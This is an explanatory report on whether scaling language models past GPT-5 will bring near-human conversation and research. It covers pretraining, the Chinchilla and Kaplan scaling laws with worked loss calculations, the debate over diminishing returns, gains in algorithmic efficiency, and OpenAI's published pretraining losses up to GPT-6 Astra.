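# Will scaling language models beyond GPT-5 produce near-human conversation and research?

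## What the question is and how language models are built

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. People use it through products such as ChatGPT to write, program, look things up and talk. The best-known series is GPT, from the American company OpenAI. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the third model, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and they found that the increase in size greatly improved its performance on tasks it had not been specially trained to do.

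Forecasters have since extended that finding, predicting that each generation will be much more capable than the last, until models converse and do research about as well as people. Some of the boldest statements come from the companies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with humans but doesn't specify which humans, and it covers a great deal of work that is neither conversation nor research.

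### The claims inside the forecast

The usual forecast runs four claims together, and each could be true without the others.

One meaning of the question is whether later generations of language model products will be much more capable, whatever the cause. A company could improve its products with larger models, cleaner data, new training methods or better software around the same model.

The question also presupposes that scaling is the cause. In the narrow sense, scaling means more parameters, more text and more computing power in the first stage of training. A looser sense also includes the computing power used for later training and for longer work on each answer. The choice matters because informed people disagree about where recent gains came from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, earlier improvements came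 largely from bigger models and more data, but those since January 2025 came increasingly from later training and extra computing at the time of use. OpenAI argued in a November 2026 essay that the later methods mostly draw out abilities that the first stage has already created. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because these methods depend on the model already having the abilities, and hidden abilities are of little use until someone finds a way to draw them out.

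The remaining two claims are that the resulting models will converse like a person and that they will do research like a person. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because the two tasks differ in how many people can do them and how quickly mistakes show. Most adults can hold a conversation, and a bad reply is usually obvious within seconds. Few people do research, a project can take years, and a mistake may take years more to surface.

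Some people also claim that current models are already as capable as a person with a search engine. This claim is about the present, so its truth doesn't depend on whether further scaling works. It could be wrong in either direction, since a model might do better than such a person on one task and worse on another.

### Pretraining

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a string of tokens, a model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris", with a little on words such as "a" or "the". The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the calculation again. A 500-word reply requires several hundred repetitions of this process.

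A language model predicts the next word using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size usually means how many it has. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, gives more influence to the earlier words that matter most for the next prediction.

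Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

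This stage has grown a great deal. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European law, puts the text data for that model's whole training at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include web pages, source code, partners' archives, examples of office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals, and text generated by earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A gain from one generation to the next can therefore come from better data as well as more data, which makes it harder to test the claim that scaling is the cause.

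Developers track pretraining with a score called log-perplexity, or simply loss. Suppose that the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*. The penalty for that prediction is −ln *p*:

- a probability of 100% costs nothing
- 50% costs about 0.69
- 10% costs about 2.3
- 1% costs about 4.6

Log-perplexity is the average of these penalties over text the model has not seen, so lower is better. It cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because no one could predict every word a writer chooses. OpenAI measures it on its own program code, where it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. Those scores are not comparable with scores on news articles or novels, because log-perplexity also depends on the text.

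Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. That is more than 300 times GPT-3's total. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas and told Axios it was the company's largest training run so far.

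### Post-training, reasoning and agents

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can score the answers, which suits qualities such as helpfulness and tone. Scoring can also be automatic, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

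Post-training apparently added little ability to the models of 2023. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the version trained on human ratings did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Training on human ratings had changed how GPT-4 behaved more than what it knew. That result fits the view that a model's ability comes mainly from pretraining, but it predates the training method that has since mattered most.

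In 2022 researchers found that large models solved more mathematical and logical problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Even adding "Let's think step by step" helped. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to work this way without such prompts. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such training teaches models to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes.

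The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which two models try to solve a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then makes up a justification for each line. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and correctly chooses the coffee bean. It uses more computing power each time it answers a question this way.

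Reasoning also complicates the use of loss as a measure of progress, because two models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do. OpenAI concedes, in the same essay that promotes the measure, that chains of thought drastically increase ability without changing perplexity.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a file store. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action until the task is finished or has failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, lists jobs including researching a topic online and drafting a summary, analysing scientific data and plotting it, and installing and testing software.

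Fairly comparing a language model with a person using a search engine requires specifying which tools each may use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other software. A model without tools answers from its weights alone, much as a person answers from memory, but ChatGPT can search the web.

### OpenAI's generations

The table follows OpenAI's main releases. The descriptions of the first four models come largely from OpenAI's November 2026 essay. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) dates the announcement of OpenAI's first reasoning model to 12 September 2024, and 9to5Mac describes the launch of GPT-5. The last row draws on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

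| Date | Model | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Coherent paragraphs of text |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | High exam scores; productive use of written-out steps |
| September 2024 | o1 | Long reasoning before each answer |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Automatic choice between a quick answer and deeper reasoning |
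| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Operating a computer, browsing, science and mathematics |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Professional documents and scientific work at lower cost |

GPT version numbers are product names, not measures of size. Size did increase with the early version numbers. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts and training compute with GPT-4, and outsiders have had to estimate both since then.

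Later version numbers follow no fixed rule. GPT-5.5 moved the number by only half a point, yet Brockman described it in April 2026 as "a new base" from a new pretraining run, in remarks quoted on the tracking page *GPT 6*. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that GPT-5.6 came out less than two months before GPT-6 Astra. The name GPT-6.2 covers two models at different prices, and only the cheaper one, Sol, had a version 6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. "The jump from GPT-5 to GPT-6" therefore refers to an interval between products, not to a known increase in computing power.

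### Which human

Whether a model is "near-human" depends on which people it is compared with and on which tasks. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, according to the abstract of the GPT-4 report, which also calls the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". Both statements can be true because the people and the tasks differ. Even among written tests, GPT-4 scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions exam but below the 5th in competitive programming.

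Four yardsticks cover most of the comparisons that researchers make:

- A layperson is an adult with no training in the subject, who answers from memory.
- A layperson with a search engine is the same adult with a browser and time to read. This person can find a date or a dosage, but may not be able to follow a technical paper or tell a sound source from a poor one.
- A specialist has trained and worked in the field and has its usual tools.
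- A research team is a group of specialists with different skills, who share equipment and data and have months or years to spend.

A layperson is the natural standard for a language model's everyday conversation, but a specialist is a fairer one when the subject is a patient's symptoms or a contract. A model's research should be compared with the work of at least a specialist, and in much of modern science with the work of a team.

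The conditions of a test matter as much as the choice of person. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard reported that it scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which remove that reasoning after every move. People keep their memory between moves, so the first setup is closer to how they play, but the standard rules are better for comparing different companies' models.

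### The parts of research

Research involves several kinds of work, and a model may be good at some and poor at others. The model's average performance across them can be misleading, because a project fails if its question is worthless or its results are misread, even if the rest is done well.

Research usually begins with searching the literature, reading it, and noticing what nobody has done. The researcher then chooses a question, which takes judgement about what is worth knowing and what is feasible with the time and equipment available. Few tests measure this skill, because the person who writes the test has already picked the question. People also chose the questions behind some of the most striking results. OpenAI says it has been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. A solution to one of them is evidence of great skill at solving problems, but it does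 not show that the model can choose a good problem.

Designing and running tests can mean doing experiments, simulations or surveys, or, in mathematics, attempting a proof. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the benchmarks on which OpenAI reports a record for GPT-6.2 Astra, measures how well a model carries out scientific work by typing commands into a computer. Judging results means deciding whether an effect is real, a fluke or a fault in the equipment. The Vals Science Index, from the same announcement, tests how well models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. Scoring is easy with a simulated system because the right answer is already known. In a laboratory it usually isn't, and the researcher also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop.

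Writing up research means describing the method, the result and its limits so that others can check the work. A language model can write fluent prose more easily than it can give an accurate account of what was done, including the attempts that failed.

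## How prediction error falls with size, data and compute

A company can usually afford its largest training run only once, so it wants a good estimate of the result before it starts. It gets that estimate from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and training compute.

### From small models to a large one

Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. They then choose a formula with a few adjustable constants and find the values that bring it closest to the recorded losses. To predict the loss of a much larger model with a much larger training budget, they put its size and budget into the formula. The only real check is to train the large model, which is so expensive that it has rarely been done.

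Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. Very small models trained on a lot of text did badly, as did large models trained on little text, so the best size for each budget was in between.

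The largest of those nine budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team extended the trend to a budget almost 200 times larger, which DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The fits implied that the best size for that budget was only 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is good evidence for the advice on how to divide a budget, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve, because the team had only two comparable runs at that scale.

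### Kaplan's law and its correction

The advice that Chinchilla overturned came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that multiplying any one of these by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When compute was used in the best way, loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is training compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss by about a fifth. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

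From the same fits, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, but GPT-3 had been trained on 300 billion.

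Kaplan and colleagues' curve was very smooth but gave bad advice about larger models, partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the small adjustments at the end reduce the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, before those final adjustments, which made short training on less text look worse than it was. They also relied mostly on very small models. According to later work summarised in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of the total in a small model.

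### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average penalty per token.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
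- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table starts with Chinchilla's size and data, then multiplies both by ten in each of two steps. Using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, each step takes 100 times as much compute.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens |
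|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Reducible loss (sum of the two) | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The first step halves the reducible loss but lowers the total by only about 6%. A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of 14%. The larger model reaches 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 18%.

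The supply of text is a practical limit on further scaling. Training at the scale in the middle column takes 14 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times GPT-3's 300 billion, and that requirement rises tenfold in the last column. The formula is based on runs that each made less than one full pass through their dataset, so it doesn't cover what happens when developers run short of text and repeat documents.

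### The uncertain floor

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped before finding the best constants, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, in line with the Chinchilla team's other two analyses.

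With the new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348, b = 0.366), the same hundredfold increase in compute still cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. The most important change for this report is in the floor, E.

E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which keeps even a perfect predictor's loss above zero. No existing model has reached this floor, so researchers infer it from where the curve seems to be levelling off. The old and new fits differ by 0.12 on the value of E, as much as the entire gain from a hundred times more compute in the table. Chinchilla's loss was therefore either 0.25 or 0.16 above the floor, depending on the fit. E also varies with the text and with how the software divides it into tokens.

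Kaplan and colleagues did not include a minimum loss in their formula, though they recognised that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. This is the main reason their law predicts a 20% cut in loss where the later one predicts 6%. Neither law gives the loss that would match human performance. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and a model could beat every person at guessing the next token while its loss remained well above E.

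### How far the curves can be trusted

Work since 2025 has mostly supported the advice to increase model size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under a range of perturbations and found that the advice held.

Predictions of the loss itself are less reliable far beyond the data used to fit them. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a new one in which size and data interact as they do in Kaplan's. When researchers fitted both to a full collection of training runs, the errors on the most distant predictions were nearly equal. When they used a sparser, L-shaped selection of those runs, the error of Chinchilla's formula was about six times larger. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses this kind of problem as the "Rashomon effect", in which different models fit the same data about equally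 well but may disagree outside it.

The constants also change with what is being predicted. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted the formula to how well the models predicted the right answers on nine benchmarks. The exponents and floors differed widely between benchmarks. When they left out one model size and predicted its results from the other sizes, the average error ranged from 5% to 24%, depending on the benchmark. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is more a reason not to reuse the constants carelessly than an estimate of the error at a large company.

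Other researchers relate compute directly to test scores instead of to loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute could be expected to reach after post-training. Estimates based on earlier models remained fairly accurate for later ones on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, the highest attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising over time, so a forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have been too low.

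### The scaling paradox

The table shows diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.123, and the second lowers it by 0.061. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord builds on these diminishing returns to argue that the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". He starts from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

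Ord's figure of a millionfold increase in compute depends on halving the whole loss under a formula with no floor. Under Chinchilla's formula, 1.69 of a loss of 1.94 is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the whole loss, but halving the reducible part takes only about a hundredfold increase. Ord adds that Chinchilla's curve bends, so that returns are worse than a power law would give. A constant floor would bend the curve this way even if the reducible part followed a perfect power law. Returns do diminish, but how bad they look depends heavily on whether one measures the whole loss or only the reducible part.

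A more basic difficulty is that loss is an average over every token, and tokens differ greatly in importance. If the whole gain of 0.123 came from one token in fifty, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the right drug, the loss on those tokens would drop by about 6.2, enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 0.2% to over 90%. Real gains are more spread out, but a small drop in average loss can still reflect a large practical improvement. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that token-by-token losses predicted test results better than the average did, and noted that scores on some tasks level off or fall as average loss improves.

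Ord accepts that real-world value may grow much faster than the technical measures. He attributes AI companies' enthusiasm to the room they had to spend more and the size of the prize, which might include replacing more than half of human labour. A process with poor returns can still be a good investment if the company reaches something valuable before it runs out of money, chips or text.

In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the writer Gwern objects that returns to scaling have always diminished, so the phrase "diminishing returns" is informative only when results fall below what the known power laws predict. This distinction is useful because a modest gain from a far more expensive model may simply confirm the law. But it doesn't answer Ord's worry about cost. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says he is neutral on whether the laws will continue to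 hold. He argues that inputs cannot keep growing exponentially forever, and he expects scaling to become perhaps half as important to progress as it has been since 2020.

In the same thread, Ben West raised OpenAI's argument that the value of its models rises exponentially along with their cost. OpenAI's charts showed compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that more compute led so directly to more revenue, and suggested that growing revenue might be paying for the compute. West also considered valuing a model by the human hours it replaces. Doubling the length of task it can do would then only double its value, which would not justify more than doubling the cost, but West thought this too simple. Their disagreement depends on how value changes with ability, which neither had measurements of.

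Thresholds are one reason value might jump. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem a $100 query cannot. The example concerns compute spent on an answer, but the same reasoning applies to training. If a slightly better model can finish a proof that its predecessor cannot, the last small improvement is worth as much as the proof. The same improvement may add almost nothing to a casual chat that was already satisfactory.

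### Reaching the same loss with less compute

The formula also assumes fixed methods, but methods improve. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on how efficiently developers turn hardware into useful training, as well as on the exponent. Repeated efficiency gains can keep progress going even as the curve flattens.

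Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance when methods or data improve. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a developer with the same amount of compute as before can train as though they had three times as much. Researchers call this adjusted amount effective compute.

For pretraining, several estimates put the gain in efficiency at about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a gain of about three times a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. If the compute needed halves every eight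 months, efficiency alone would supply the hundredfold increase in the table in just under four and a half years. However, existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which takes its own figure from earlier work.

Estimates that include post-training or measure abilities are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for all training was ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the compute behind successive models that reached the same score on an index of abilities. Such comparisons often rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of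 the method could turn a fivefold saving between two models a month apart into a rate of 5¹² a year. About three times a year is the safer figure for prediction loss. The rate for overall ability is probably higher but much less certain.

It is also unclear how much gains in efficiency are independent of scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed common improvements from small transformers one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the move to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's, both of which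 have benefits that depend on scale.

This result qualifies Ord's claim that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without improving how returns scale, since the transformer apparently did improve the scaling. However, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent gain, since abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. To the extent that Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company that stopped increasing its compute would also lose some of the efficiency gains that were expected to compensate.

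## What pretraining delivered from GPT-4 to GPT-6

Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, outsiders had little data to check the scaling laws against. OpenAI had stopped publishing its training compute, and it published no losses until November 2026. For most of that time, people judged pretraining by leaks and by how good the new products seemed. Both suggested that progress had stalled, and the losses later showed that it had, until early 2026.

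### Reports of disappointment in 2024

Late in 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to the reporting summarised in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had promised its largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for "later this year", then deleted those words from its website.

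The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this account. It wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as the scaling laws implied, and that Anthropic was using it privately to generate training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a financial motive to do this. It charged $75 per million tokens of output from the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if training could give the smaller model most of the larger one's abilities, few customers would have a reason to pay five times as much. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion in the same way. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a model can improve exactly as much as the scaling laws predict and still disappoint a company that hoped for another GPT-4.

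In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining was coming to an end. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the policy writer Dean Ball recounted Sutskever's reason, which was that developers had run out of internet text. Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that Sutskever had said pretraining "as we know it" was ending. With that qualifier, the remark has held up fairly well, because OpenAI didn't simply collect more of the web for GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model partly on work it had commissioned from professionals and on text from its own earlier models.

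### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Outside estimates put its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, while earlier full generations had brought increases closer to a hundredfold. Many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. In Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

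GPT-5 followed in August 2025. To continue the pattern of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. On that estimate, a larger pretraining run cannot be the reason that GPT-5 was a better product than GPT-4.5. In October 2025, Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that growth in pretraining compute had stalled and that people should expect less progress from added compute than they had thought.

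### Two explanations for the pause

One explanation is that OpenAI had too few chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. A comparison with GPT-4 gives a higher figure. According to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100 is about three times as good, so a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would take about 800,000 H100s for the same period, more than OpenAI had.

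OpenAI also needed its chips for other work. By one estimate, it spent 44% of its compute on answering users, and its researchers needed much of the rest for experiments. Very few data centres could have held such a run, and splitting it between sites would have made it less efficient.

The other explanation is that developers had found cheaper improvements elsewhere. For a time, training models to reason gave gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". Better training methods also improved models cheaply. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers blamed weaker algorithms.

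The timing of progress fits this second explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that abilities began to improve faster around when developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. One of its four measures, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions.

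If either explanation was right, large pretraining runs should have resumed once new data centres opened or post-training became expensive. If pretraining had instead stopped working, new runs would have reduced loss only a little further. Researchers at Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year. They expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch's Josh You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

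### The losses OpenAI published

In his November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the base-model losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss then barely moved for almost three years, through GPT-5.2, according to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The exception was GPT-4.5, at 0.876. Loss fell again with GPT-5.3, reached roughly GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5, and then dropped below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 produced the mathematical results that OpenAI considers groundbreaking.

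*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these scores use natural logarithms, so they convert to probabilities by the formula e^−loss. GPT-4 gave the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of 40%, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it 47%. With base-2 logarithms, the same scores would have meant 53% and 59%.

The gain of seven percentage points compounds over a passage. The newer model gives the exact text of a typical 20-token line of code about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 would.

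*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is this high largely because OpenAI's base models hardly improved for a long stretch beforehand. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.064 a year, while the average from GPT-4's release to November 2026 is only about 0.04 a year. The recent fall is still the fastest sustained one in the series, but it covers less than a year.

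Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where the average probability of the correct token would be about 50%. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that loss in five or six months at the recent pace, or in about three years at the earlier one. He says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and it wasn't clear in advance that mathematical and cybersecurity skills would appear at the losses where they did. The series is therefore a much better basis for predicting the next loss than for predicting what a model with that loss will do.

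### What ended the pause

The fall in 2026 is strong evidence that pretraining had not stopped working, but how much of the fall came from scale is less clear.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation of its own work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a possible history. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the technical problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, and that date is close to the bend in METR's graph. Outsiders think large runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between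 Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another one. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

Judging by the losses, GPT-4.5 probably fell short of the scaling curve, which gives some support to the idea that OpenAI had technical trouble. A later model reached a loss of 0.76 on this code, so the irreducible loss can be no higher than that, and at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, so GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 by at least 0.044. It improved by about 0.034. This calculation is rough because it uses constants fitted to other text and an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. It also leaves out two years of better methods, which should have made the improvement even larger.

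The dates also fit the chip shortage. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had just come online when Transformer described it in 2025. The following year, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas, in what it called its largest training run. That matches Epoch AI's forecast, though OpenAI may be counting post-training compute. On the model's launch page, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

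The plot omits the compute behind each point. Raschka wants to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would test a scaling law. A loss that falls over time could reflect larger runs, better methods, cleaner data or a larger share of code in the training mix.

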